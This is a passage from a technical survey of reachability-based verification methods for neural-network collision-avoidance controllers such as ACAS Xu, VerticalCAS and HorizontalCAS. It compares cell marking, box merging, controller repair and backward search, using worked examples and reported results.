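In the analyses described so far, new sets arise at every step, and the program must either merge them or follow each one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, instead choose the sets in advance. They divide the whole state space into boxes, called cells, and keep track of which cells the vehicle could be in:

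1. For each cell and each previous advisory, a network verifier lists the advisories that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
2. The program marks every cell in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each advisory on its list, it encloses all the states that the vehicle could reach one second later.
4. It marks every cell that this enclosure touches. These are the reachable cells for the next second.
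5. It repeats the last two steps until it marks a collision cell or the marks stop changing.

With N cells and P advisories, the verifier tracks at most N × P combinations at any time, however many paths lead to them, because two paths that arrive in the same cell with the same advisory produce the same mark. It analyses each combination only once, before the tracking begins, whereas Clavière and colleagues pass every new set through a network at every step.

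If the marks are the same for two seconds in a row, they never change again, so the proof covers all future time. The marks could also repeat in a longer cycle, because there are only finitely many ways to mark the cells.

Marking is a kind of merging, because one cell stands for everything that arrives in it. Unlike a convex hull, it does not fill the gap between distant sets. In the earlier false collision, one intruder passed on the left and another on the right. Small enough cells would leave the space between them unmarked.

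### Rounding up at every step

The cells introduce a different error. If an enclosure extends past the corner of a cell by one foot in each direction, the program marks all four cells around that corner and, in the next step, treats every state in them as reachable.

A made-up one-dimensional example shows how this adds up. A vehicle starts between 0 and 100 ft and moves forward 34 ft per step. The table gives the range of positions that the program marks for each of two cell widths.

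| Steps | Real positions (ft) | Marked, 100 ft cells | Marked, 10 ft cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| 1 | 34 to 134 | 0 to 200 | 30 to 140 |
| 2 | 68 to 168 | 0 to 300 | 60 to 180 |
| 10 | 340 to 440 | 0 to 1,100 | 300 to 500 |

The marked range grows by one cell width per step. With 100 ft cells, its front edge moves almost three times as fast as the vehicle, and its rear edge never moves. Julian and Kochenderfer point out that a cell reachable from itself stays marked forever. They met this problem in a standard test case, a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Large cells made the car appear to get stuck on the hillside, so they divided each cell that led back to itself until it no longer did, and ended up with 341,523 cells.

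They also used that test to estimate how much precision the method loses. They proved that the car always reaches its goal if disturbances change its acceleration command by at most 0.25. In 10,000 simulations with the worst disturbances, the car still reached the goal when that limit was raised to 0.5.

As in the earlier analyses, the program also encloses the motion loosely and applies every possible advisory to the whole set. Some newer controllers avoid the second problem because their training fixes one command per cell. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) illustrates the combined effect with one starting cell that grows to four cells after one step and nine after two, although the real set after two steps is smaller than three cells.

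They also analysed a camera-based emergency brake that acts 20 times per second. Their 10,000 cells are each 0.6 m long and 0.3 m/s wide, so a car slower than 12 m/s moves less than one cell length per step. The method could not prove any cell safe, because even a nearly stationary car 60 m from the obstacle appeared able to move forward one cell per step until it hit.

Cai and colleagues reduce this error by analysing several steps as one large network and rounding only at the end. With three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe, found collisions from 3,463 others in simulation, and left 3,868 undecided. When the brake acted only five times per second, the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because the car moved further between roundings, though the slower brake was slightly worse at avoiding collisions.

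Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, link all the steps of a run in one computation and split sets only where the bounds are too loose. Splitting at intermediate steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

### The vertical system

Julian and Kochenderfer first applied the cells to an aircraft system, VerticalCAS, which tells an aircraft to climb or descend and which the VCAS benchmark is based on. The intruder flies level, and the two aircraft lose horizontal separation at the end of a 40-second countdown. By then they must be at least 100 ft apart vertically.

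The first analysis used 3.65 million cells across the nine previous advisories. The verifier Reluplex took 175 CPU-hours to answer 32.8 million queries, each of which checked whether the network could give a certain advisory in a certain cell. Later that year, Julian and Kochenderfer repeated the analysis with ReluVal and a new grid. It had 380 intervals for relative altitude, 43 for the ownship's climb rate and 40 for the countdown, or 653,600 cells for each previous advisory. ReluVal answered 52.5 million queries in 5.54 CPU-hours, about a fiftieth of the CPU time per query, although the networks were slightly larger.

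They also tightened the enclosure of the motion. Let h be the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration. After one second,

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a,

where the prime marks the new value. The acceleration cancels in the sum 2h′ + v′ = 2h − v. Bounds on this sum cut off corners of the box around the new states, so the enclosure touches fewer cells.

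The pilot may deviate from the expected acceleration by up to δ. With δ = 0, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft are at least 390 ft apart when the countdown ends. The marks stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof covers all later times. The proof also succeeded at δ = 5 ft/s², but with a separation of only 101 ft, and it failed at 6 ft/s².

It also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. To model this delay, the program has to store the last three advisories with each cell, which allows up to 9³ = 729 histories per cell instead of nine. A plausible cause of the collisions it found is that the system orders a descent but the pilot, still following an older advisory, climbs past the intruder. The system then orders a climb just as the pilot begins to descend, and the cycle can repeat. After Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against reversing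 direction more than once, the program proved the system safe with the same delay.

The proof covers only these networks. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows a larger vertical network reversing unsafely, commanding a strong descent right after a command to climb.

### The horizontal system

HorizontalCAS gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu but is easier to analyse. The ownship always flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, and each of the 40 networks has five hidden layers of only 25 nodes. Julian and Kochenderfer also changed the networks' inputs from distance and angle to the coordinates x and y, because bounds on the aircraft's motion were loose when computed in distance and angle.

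Bak and Tran correctly cite 74 million cells and 227 CPU-hours for this analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer used 74.1 million cells, with headings divided into one-degree steps. Checking five possible advisories for each of 40 networks in every cell required 14.8 billion queries. The 227 hours cover these queries but not the tracking of reachable cells. Bak and Tran's backward search later took about a minute at the same speeds, with larger networks but rounded inputs.

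If the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the expected rate, the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart. This proof also extends to all future time. But it has little tolerance for other conditions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| slightly uncertain turn rates | not proved safe |
| turn rates uncertain by 0.2 degrees per second, networks retrained to alert more often | proved safe |
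| position errors of up to 5% of the distance | not proved safe |
| both aircraft equally fast | not proved safe |

To allow for sensor errors, the program enlarges each cell before analysing the network. This made the analysis take about a hundred times as long. Many cells also allowed both strong left and strong right, whatever the previous advisory, so the ownship seemed able to alternate between them until it collided. When the two aircraft flew at equal speeds, rounding moved the intruder closer than it could really get.

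### Collisions between two checks

Clavière and colleagues object that the method checks for collisions only at separate instants. How much this matters depends on the margin. In the horizontal system, the distance between the aircraft can change by at most 200 + 185 = 385 ft per second. Any moment between two checks is at most half a second from one of them, so the distance can be at most about 193 ft smaller than at the nearer check. If the distance is at least 1,046 ft at every check, it never falls below about 850 ft, and the objection doesn't overturn the result.

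The time between checks does matter for the vertical system at δ = 5 ft/s². The proved separation exceeds the limit by only 1 ft, and a climb or descent of 2,500 ft per minute changes the separation by about 21 ft in half a second, so the aircraft could be too close between two checks.

Clavière and colleagues also criticise the method for exploring the whole state space. This does waste work, but the program can reuse the lists of possible advisories, which depend only on the networks and the cells. If the turn rates or starting positions change, the program only has to repeat the tracking, which took a few seconds in the car example.

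### Small unmanned aircraft

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They trained 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 nodes. Together the networks take up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the original table. They choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of its states.

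The team first tested the networks on their own. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and measured the share of each box's volume where they could prove that the network gives that advisory. They sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks, leaving out five networks that a constant could replace. The proven share was 99.66% for the median network but only 67.03% for the worst, and every network gave a wrong advisory somewhere.

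For the closed loop, Irfan and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 186 ft/s and the intruder's at 142 ft/s. They tried two grids, both with smaller cells near the collision circle and headings in steps of one degree:

| | Coarse grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| intervals for x and y | 136 and 140 | 334 and 288 |
| average cell size (ft) | 539 × 524 | 220 × 255 |
| cells | 6.86 million | 34.6 million |
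| average time per network | about 3 hours | about 4 hours |
| verdict | not proved safe | proved safe |

The fine grid has five times as many cells but took only a third longer, probably because ReluVal works faster on smaller boxes. The aircraft speeds are a bigger obstacle, because dividing each one into just ten intervals would multiply the number of cells by a hundred.

With the fine grid, the team proved that the aircraft are at least 1,000 ft apart when they reach the same altitude, so the wrong advisories found in the first test do not lead to a collision under these assumptions. A wrong turn for one second moves the aircraft only slightly, and the networks can correct it later.

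The next table shows how the proved separation shrinks as the turn rates of both aircraft become less certain. It also compares the networks with the original table, and encounters that start at different altitudes with encounters at the same altitude throughout. The required separation is 500 ft.

| Turn-rate uncertainty (degrees/s) | Networks, different altitudes (ft) | Original table, different altitudes (ft) | Networks, same altitude (ft) | Original table, same altitude (ft) |
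|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

The networks could be proved safe in every case where the table could, and in some where it could not. The motion model favours both by using 3.5 degrees per second for a strong turn, although the advisory stands for 3. Only an uncertainty of 0.5 includes the weaker turn, and at that level safety is proved only for aircraft that are at the same altitude from the start.

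### Why coarse cells can be enough

In the fine grid, an average cell is about half as wide as the radius of the collision circle, and the program rounds up to whole cells every second. The proof still succeeds because the controller has time to open a much larger gap than it needs, so rounding can use up much of that gap without producing a false collision. In encounters at different altitudes, the countdown starts at 100 seconds, and in encounters at the same altitude, the intruder starts more than 36,000 ft away.

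A larger margin can replace a finer grid. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the horizontal networks to alert more often. The extra alerts were a drawback, but they could then prove the networks safe with less certain turn rates.

They also tested how late the horizontal system can start to act. They excluded starting positions from which an intruder could come within 2,000 ft of the ownship in less than a given time if the ownship flew straight. The program proved the system safe with a limit of 24 seconds but marked a collision cell with a limit of 20 seconds. A head-on intruder arrives after about six seconds in the encounters that Clavière and colleagues studied, so rounding of this size would probably have produced many more false collisions there.

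## Merging neighbouring boxes for controllers trained on a grid

Julian and Kochenderfer defined their cells after training their networks, so a verifier had to work out which advisories each network could give in each cell. Tian, Zhi and colleagues build the cells into the controller before training it (*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, 2024). During training and in use, a fixed layer in front of the network replaces each measurement with the interval it falls in. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, for example, 0.31 and 0.38 both become "0.3 to 0.4", so the network receives the same input for both.

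All states in a cell therefore get the same action, and running the network once gives that action. The analysis doesn't need to bound the network's scores, so it works for networks of any type and size. It also avoids the false branches that loose score bounds create, as in the earlier example, where weak left stayed on the list although the action was always strong left. It works even for networks that output a number, such as an acceleration, because a finite grid allows only finitely many outputs.

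This analysis requires engineers to train a new controller and keep the rounding layer in the version they deploy. The ACAS Xu prototypes do not round their inputs, so the analysis cannot check them as they are.

### Cut, move, merge

The analysis program, BBReach, follows boxes of vehicle states. In each control step, it does the following:

1. It cuts every box along the grid lines, so that each piece lies in a single cell.
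2. It runs the network once for each piece to find the action.
3. It encloses the motion of each piece under that action, using Ariadne, a program for analysing hybrid systems.
4. It merges boxes that lie close together.

Suppose a vehicle's state is a single coordinate x, the cells are 1 m wide and the current box is [2.6, 3.3]. The grid line at 3 cuts it into [2.6, 3] and [3, 3.3]. If the action moves the vehicle 0.50 m in the first cell and 0.51 m in the second, the pieces move to [3.10, 3.50] and [3.51, 3.81]. They are one centimetre apart, and merging them gives [3.10, 3.81]. This box lies in a single cell, so the next step needs only one run of the network.

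Here the number of boxes grows because the analysis cuts them along grid lines, rather than because it branches. A box narrower than a cell can still cross one grid line in every dimension, which gives 2ⁿ pieces in n dimensions. With four state variables, one box can become 16 after one step and 256 after two if the analysis never merges them.

### When two boxes count as neighbours

Tian and colleagues merge two boxes if one contains the other, if they overlap, or if the gap between them is no larger than a threshold h, which has one value for each dimension. They also merge boxes linked by a chain of neighbours. The merged box is the smallest box that contains the whole group.

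The following made-up boxes show all three cases for h = (0.02, 0.02), a threshold Tian and colleagues also use to illustrate the rule.

| Box | Range of x | Range of y | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.20 | contains B |
| B | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.18 | lies inside A |
| C | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 | overlaps A |
| D | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.28 | 0.01 from C |
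| E | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.28 | none (0.05 from D) |

A, B, C and D merge into [0.10, 0.40] × [0.10, 0.28]. D is 0.11 away from A, far more than the threshold, but C connects them. E stays separate. The four boxes cover an area of 0.0282 and the merged box covers 0.054. Nearly half of the merged box therefore consists of false states.

The threshold limits how many boxes can remain, because two boxes stay separate only if the gap between them exceeds h in at least one dimension. A 1 × 1 region with h = (0.02, 0.02) can hold at most 51 × 51 = 2,601 such boxes, however many steps the analysis covers. In four dimensions the same calculation gives about 6.8 million, so the limit soon becomes too large to be useful as dimensions are added.

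### Different actions in one box

Clavière and colleagues merged only boxes with the same command. BBReach merges boxes regardless of action, and the two pieces in the one-dimensional example ended up in one box although they had moved under different actions.

This is sound because the old actions no longer matter. At the start of the next step, BBReach cuts the merged box along the grid again and looks up the action for each piece. Every state in the box, real or false, then gets the action the controller would choose there. The box still contains false states that the vehicle never reaches, but none of them is given another state's action.

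In ACAS Xu, the next advisory also depends on the previous one, so a program would have to sort the boxes by advisory first and merge neighbours only within each group.

How often boxes merge depends on how much the action changes from one cell to the next. Suppose the state consists of a position in metres and a speed in metres per second, and the network sets the acceleration for each 0.1-second step. If the accelerations on the two sides of a grid line differ by 0.2 m/s², two states that start next to each other across the line end the step with speeds 0.02 m/s apart and positions 0.001 m apart. With h = (0.02, 0.02), the pieces are still neighbours. If the acceleration changes this little across every grid line, all the pieces of a box merge back into one box after every step.

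Larger jumps keep the boxes separate. A strong left turn and a strong right turn, each held for one second, produce headings that differ by six degrees, or about 0.105 radians. With a heading threshold of 0.02 radians, narrow boxes from these two turns would not be merged. The rule would also have prevented the earlier false collision, because the set for the intruder passing on the left was 1,800 ft from the set for the intruder passing on the right.

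### A chain around an obstacle

That protection fails if other boxes fill the space between two distant ones. For example, a vehicle with an uncertain starting position may drive along a road that bends at a right angle around an obstacle. At a given moment, it may be on the stretch before the bend or the one after it.

Let the obstacle be the square [0.4, 0.6] × [0.4, 0.6]. The possible positions form 17 boxes, each 0.10 wide and 0.10 high, with gaps of 0.01 between them. Nine lie side by side along the bottom, from x = 0 to x = 0.98. The other eight are stacked above the last of these, up to y = 0.98. With h = (0.02, 0.02), each box is a neighbour of the next, so all 17 merge into the single box [0, 0.98] × [0, 0.98].

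None of the 17 boxes comes within 0.28 of the obstacle, but the merged box contains all of it, so the analysis would report a collision by the next step. About 82% of the merged box is false states, and its upper left corner is 0.88 from the nearest real state, which is 44 times the threshold.

A smaller h would not solve the problem, because the boxes could be touching. The threshold limits the gap between two neighbours but not the length of the chain, so it does not limit the total error. A maximum size for merged boxes would limit the total error, but the verifier would have more boxes to follow.

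The same thing can happen in dimensions other than position. If a chain of boxes runs from "near and slow" to "far and fast", its bounding box includes "near and fast", which may be the only combination that leads to a crash.

### Seven tasks and 28 networks

Tian and colleagues tested BBReach on seven control tasks with 28 networks in total. They compared it with Verisig 2.0 and Polar, two tools that replace the network with a polynomial and a bound on the error. Tian and colleagues say such approximations are slow, overestimate the reachable states and work only for certain types of network. BBReach produced tighter reachable sets in less time, and the controllers with a rounding layer performed about as well as ordinary ones.

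However, the tools did not analyse the same networks. BBReach needs networks with a rounding layer, while the other two tools analysed networks without one. The results therefore reflect differences in both training and analysis, and cannot isolate the effect of merging. For example, a controller with a rounding layer might steer the vehicle along paths that are easier to enclose, which would improve BBReach's results even if its merging method did not. The comparison is still useful to an engineer who can choose how to train a controller.

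Tian and colleagues also measured the effects of merging and of grid size. They show the numbers of boxes only in plots and do not state which threshold h they used, so an engineer cannot work out from the results the benefits and drawbacks of a particular threshold.

A finer grid requires more computation, because each cell needs one run of the network and one enclosure of the motion. A 1 × 1 box aligned with the grid covers 100 cells if each is 0.1 wide, and 400 if each is 0.05 wide. Smaller cells usually have tighter enclosures, but merging then puts the results back into one large box. Changing the grid also changes the controller, because it changes which states share an action, so any test of grid sizes compares controllers as well as analyses.

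### Merging only inside a cell

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues describe a later program, ReachECO, in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. It uses the cells to limit the error of each merge. Their controllers are logic circuits that can be trained like neural networks. These circuits also assign one fixed action to each cell. ReachECO, too, cuts boxes along the cell boundaries and moves each piece under its action. It then merges all boxes that fall in the same cell, whatever the gap between them.

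Kresse and colleagues call this more aggressive than BBReach's own rule. Within a cell it is, since two tiny boxes in opposite corners become one box that may fill the cell. But a merged box never extends beyond its cell, so at the moment of the merge a false state is at most one cell width from a real state in each dimension. In the example with the bend in the road, cells 0.1 wide would keep all false states within 0.1 of the road, and the obstacle is 0.28 away.

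The number of boxes can't exceed the number of cells. In one of the study's tasks, a car has to steer around two obstacles, and the grid has 20 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 40,000 cells.

ReachECO is also more precise than Julian and Kochenderfer's method, which marks whole cells. In the earlier example of a vehicle that moves 34 ft per step, marking cells 100 ft wide gave a range of 0 to 1,100 ft after ten steps. ReachECO would keep only the occupied part of each cell, such as [34, 100] and [100, 134] after the first step, and would give the exact range of 340 to 440 ft after the tenth.

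### How the repair works

When a proof fails, ReachECO changes the controller until the proof succeeds. It computes the reachable boxes step by step until one fails, meaning that the vehicle could violate the safety condition during the next step or enter a region from which a violation is known to be unavoidable. It then looks for a different action in that box's cell. If no action helps, it goes back to the box that led to the failing one and looks for actions that keep the vehicle safe for two steps, then three, and so on.

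Separate repairs can conflict because each cell can have only one action. A constraint solver therefore looks for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. The program then repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Kresse and colleagues tried this on a car that follows another at a constant speed. They trained five controllers, and 12.2% to 33.4% of each controller's 1,000 simulated runs ended in a collision. After the repair, ReachECO proved all five safe for unlimited time, because the boxes eventually stopped covering any new states.

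| Method | Time (s) | States with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 | 8.2% |
| BBReach with repeated retraining | 25 | 96.9% |

Both methods in the table were given a formula for the states from which a collision is unavoidable. The figures are averages over the five controllers, for starting distances of up to 100 m. Kresse and colleagues used their own version of BBReach, and the retraining accounts for much of the difference, so the table does not compare two ways of merging.

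Without the formula, ReachECO can find dangerous regions as it runs. For starting distances of up to 30 m, doing so reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29 seconds, because the program had to search fewer steps ahead. With the formula, it took 3 seconds.

### False alarms from merging

To go back from a failing box, the program needs a record of where the box came from. A merged box may have several parents, so ReachECO keeps a list of the possible parents of every merged box. If a merged box fails, the program repeats the last step from those parents alone, without merging.

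If the violation disappears, merging caused it, and the controller needs no repair. The program then records the time step and the cell in a list that Kresse and colleagues call a merge mask, and does not merge there again. If some of the separate boxes still fail, each failing box has a single parent from which the search for a repair can continue. When the search has to go further back, the program repeats the earlier steps in the same way.

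The car-following task makes it easy to construct such a false alarm. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 100 m/s every second, which is much stronger than any real car's brakes. A car that closes at speed v then needs v²/200 metres to avoid a collision. Suppose one cell covers distances from 0 to 2.5 m and closing speeds from 15 to 20 m/s, and the controller brakes fully throughout the cell. The analysis has found two boxes in it:

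| Box | Distance (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Longest braking distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| near and slow | 1.3 to 1.4 | 15 to 15.5 | 1.20 |
| far and fast | 2.2 to 2.4 | 19.5 to 20 | 2.00 |
| merged | 1.3 to 2.4 | 15 to 20 | 2.00 |

The car stops in time from every state in the first two boxes. The merged box also contains a false state in which the car is 1.3 m away and closing at 20 m/s, and from there it collides after about 0.08 seconds, within the same control step. ReachECO would repeat the previous step without merging, find that both boxes are safe and leave the controller unchanged. Sorting the boxes by command would not have prevented the false alarm, because both lie in the same cell and get the same action.

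After undoing a merge, Duggirala and Bak's program continues to follow the smaller groups, while ReachECO first checks whether the violation remains after a single step without merging. ReachECO's corrections also end, because its merge mask has at most one entry for each combination of time step and cell, and ReachECO never removes an entry.

Kresse and colleagues describe merging as essential for this kind of analysis, but they report neither a run without merging nor the number of false alarms that merging caused. Their results therefore do not show how much time the rule saves or how often the program has to correct it.

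### Repairs that the controller may not need

Undoing merges does not remove errors that come from enclosing the motion. For the car that steers around obstacles, ReachECO divides each one-second step into ten parts. For each part, it encloses the car's starting positions in a box and widens the box on every side by the distance the car could travel in that time. At 1 m/s, this adds 0.1 m on every side. If the widened box touches an obstacle, the program tries again with 100 parts, which reduces the margin to 0.01 m.

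If the violation remains, ReachECO changes the controller, even though the enclosure may still be the cause. This may have happened with the steering task. The original controller showed no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one at the third time step. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 cells in 42 seconds and then proved the new controller safe. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether those cells contained rare but real dangers or only false states.

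The program analyses the repaired controller again before declaring it safe, so an unnecessary repair does not weaken the proof, but it may change the vehicle's behaviour for no good reason. If the enclosures are so loose that no available action seems safe, the program returns "unknown", even though a safe controller may exist.

The third task, docking a spacecraft, shows how small the changes can be. The spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it comes closer. Its state has four variables, each divided into 162 intervals, which makes about 690 million cells. The analysis takes more than 850 one-second steps to bring every box to the goal.

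| Controller | Simulated runs without a violation, from the starting region | Cells changed | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 |

ReachECO proved all three controllers safe until docking. The third clearly needed a repair. The first also had no violations in simulations from a much wider range of positions, so its five changes may again have been a response to false states.

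In the 2025 ARCH competition, no tool could prove the docking task safe for the whole starting region, even though the region was smaller and the proof only had to cover 40 steps. As with BBReach, part of ReachECO's advantage comes from the controller. The competition uses an ordinary network with smooth outputs, which a tool has to approximate, while ReachECO can look up the exact action for every box.

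## Searching backward from collisions to find real counterexamples

Every analysis of ACAS Xu described so far computes forward from the start of an encounter. If a computed set touches the collision circle, an engineer still has to check whether the collision is real. Bak and Tran start from the collisions and compute which earlier states could have led to them. If this search reaches a state in which an encounter can begin, they can run the actual networks from that state.

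A backward search also starts with fewer sets. An encounter begins when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, the limit of the networks' operating range, while every collision happens within 500 ft. Four squares with sides of 500 ft cover the collision circle, but covering a single ring at 60,760 ft would take more than 700.

### Rounding what the controller sees

To search one step backward, the program has to know in which states the controller would have given a particular command. No short formula describes those states for a neural network, so Bak and Tran analyse a modified controller that rounds the state before running the network. They divide five quantities into cells: the ownship's position relative to the intruder (x and y), the ownship's heading, and the two speeds. The intruder's heading needs no cells, because the encounter can be rotated until the intruder flies due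 east. The controller runs the network on one representative point in each cell, with the position at the cell's centre, and uses the resulting command for every state in the cell, as the controllers in the previous section do.

Those controllers were trained with the rounding in place. The ACAS Xu networks were not, so rounding changes their behaviour near decision boundaries. In the earlier obstacle example, the controller turns if the obstacle is less than 200 ft to either side. With cells 500 ft wide, the cell from 0 to 500 ft is centred at 250 ft, so the rounded controller holds its course even when the obstacle is 50 ft to the side. With cells 250 ft wide, the two controllers differ only between 200 and 250 ft on that side. Either controller may collide where the other does not.

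The aircraft still move from their exact positions, so the sets don't spread to whole cells at every step, unlike in Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis.

The choice of variables lets the program cut sets exactly. A star set can be cut exactly only along flat edges, and a cell defined by distance and angle would be a piece of a ring, with curved edges. The heading cells are 1.5 degrees wide, so one second of any command shifts the heading by zero, one or two whole cells. Since the speeds also never change, the program only has to cut sets by position.

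### One step back

In Bak and Tran's eight variables, one second of flight under a fixed command multiplies the state by a matrix W, which has an inverse. If S is the set of states at the end of the second, the set at the beginning is exactly

P = { W⁻¹s : s ∈ S }.

They need an enclosure only when they first describe the collision states, because the velocities with a given range of speeds and headings form a piece of a ring. They enclose this piece in a pentagon. For a heading range of 1.5 degrees, the pentagon adds speeds at most about 0.1 ft/s too high or too low.

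Suppose, for example, that the intruder flies east at 600 ft/s and the ownship flies west at 700 ft/s under "clear of conflict". At the end of a second, the ownship is somewhere in the square [0, 500] × [0, 500], measured from the intruder. One second earlier it was 1,300 ft further east, in [1300, 1800] × [0, 500]. This rectangle overlaps the cells centred at x = 1250 and x = 1750. If the rounded controller gives "clear of conflict" in the first cell and a turn in the second, only the part from 1300 to 1500 could have led to the collision.

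In general, the program knows which command was in force during the last second, but not which command came before it. That earlier command determines which network was in use. The program therefore does the following:

1. It computes P for the command in force.
2. For each of the five possible earlier commands, it runs the corresponding network on every cell that P overlaps.
3. It keeps the cells in which the network gives the required command.
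4. If one of these cells lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, it reports a path from the start of an encounter to a collision.
5. Otherwise it repeats the procedure from the states it has kept.

A branch ends when none of its cells gives the required command. If the aircraft are also approaching each other vertically, the time τ until they lose vertical separation grows by one second with each step back, and the program switches networks accordingly.

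### Keeping a set whole or cutting it

If every cell that P overlaps gives the required command, the program continues with P as one set. This adds no false states, because the parts of P in those cells together make up P. If any cell gives a different command, the program cuts P along the cell boundaries and follows each remaining piece separately.

Bak and Tran illustrate this with nine cells, eight of which give the right command. Their program makes eight pieces, but they note that the minimum in this case is three, because each piece has to be convex. For example, suppose the nine cells form a 3 × 3 block and the wrong one is in the middle of the top row. The two lower rows form one rectangle, and each top corner is another. Intersecting P with these three rectangles gives three convex sets that together contain all the states in P with the right command and no others.

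The convex hull of all eight cells would be the whole block, including the wrong cell, where the controller gives a different command. The search would then follow states from that cell and could trace them back to a starting state that doesn't lead to a collision. Regrouping the eight pieces into three avoids this error and still leaves five fewer sets. Bak and Tran mention this regrouping only as a possible improvement.

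### Testing for a false alarm

A path traced back from a collision to a starting state shows that the rounded controller collides, unless the path exists only because the sets covering the collision states are slightly too large. To check whether the original controller also collides, Bak and Tran simulate the encounter with the original networks from one point in the suspect set of starting states. They choose the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the set, because small numerical errors could push a point near the edge out of it.

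If the run does not end in a collision, the method halves the cell size for position, speed or heading, alternating among them, and searches again. Smaller cells bring the rounded controller closer to the original, whereas the refinement loop for hybrid systems splits sets to remove a false path.

Halving the width of the position cells multiplies the number of collision sets by four, and so does halving the speed cells, because there are two speeds. Halving the heading cells doubles the number, so halving all three multiplies it by 32. An engineer who only wants to find a real collision can avoid most of this work by first refining the regions where the previous search found one.

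### Two theorems and their limits

Bak and Tran prove that the search is sound for the rounded system, meaning that if it returns "safe" for every collision set, no run of that system ends in a collision. If there were such a run, its last state would lie in one of the collision sets. Its state one second earlier would lie in P, in a cell that gives the required command, so the program would keep it. The same argument applies to every earlier second, so the program would follow the run back to its start and report the path.

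This verdict is not guaranteed to hold for the original networks, which may give different commands near the edges of cells. It also covers only whole seconds, so the search can miss a collision between two checks. Missed collisions should be rare, because the search also includes similar runs that begin half a second earlier, and these would usually reach the circle at a whole second. But the theorem does not rule out missed collisions. The search could also follow a path forever without reaching a starting state, although Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

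In their second theorem, they prove that the repeated halving ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a real collision of the original system. For the main case, they assume that there is a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of commands and end in a collision. The sequence acts as one invertible linear map, so the ball arrives in the collision region as an ellipsoid with positive volume. Once the cells are small enough, one of the collision sets fits inside that ellipsoid, and its states trace back to starting states in the ball.

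They call this result completeness, but the process can still miss a real collision, because it can stop at a grid for which the rounded system is safe while the original system is not. If the colliding starts do not fill a ball, the proof relies on computers storing numbers with finitely many digits, so in theory the halving might have to continue down to the last digit. Neither theorem limits how long the search takes.

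### What the search found

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the full range of speeds, on a server with 128 virtual processors. They used position cells of 500 ft, speed cells of 100 ft/s and heading cells of 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision circle, and there are 11 ranges for the ownship's speed, 12 for the intruder's and 240 for the heading. With five possible last commands, and with vertical separation either fixed or shrinking, this gives

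4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

collision sets. The proof failed, usually within a minute. The starting points that the search produced led to collisions with the original networks as well.

The sets can be searched independently, so the order affects which collision turns up first, but Bak and Tran found that it made little difference to the time. They then tried narrower ranges of speed:

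| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Collision sets | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 1,267,200 | real collisions | usually under 1 minute to the first |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 3.7 million | rounded system safe | 32 minutes |
| 200 | 185 | 38,400 | rounded system safe | 60.6 seconds |

The two successful proofs used position cells of 250 ft, and the one for a fast ownship also used speed cells of 50 ft/s. The slowest of the 3.7 million cases in the fast-ownship proof took 63 seconds. When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the rounded system was no longer safe. After halving the cells further, they found a real collision at 964 ft/s.

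They chose the speeds in the last row to match Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS, which needed 227 CPU-hours for smaller networks. If all 128 processors worked for the full 60.6 seconds, the backward search used about 2.2 CPU-hours, roughly a hundredth as much. The two results are not equivalent, because the cell-based proof covers networks that do not round their inputs. Much of the reduction in computing time comes from running the network once instead of proving a property of every state in a cell.

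### A collision that the system causes

In one of the real collisions, the ownship flies at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s. The intruder starts 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left, on a heading about 17 degrees to the right of the ownship's. Both aircraft are at the same altitude.

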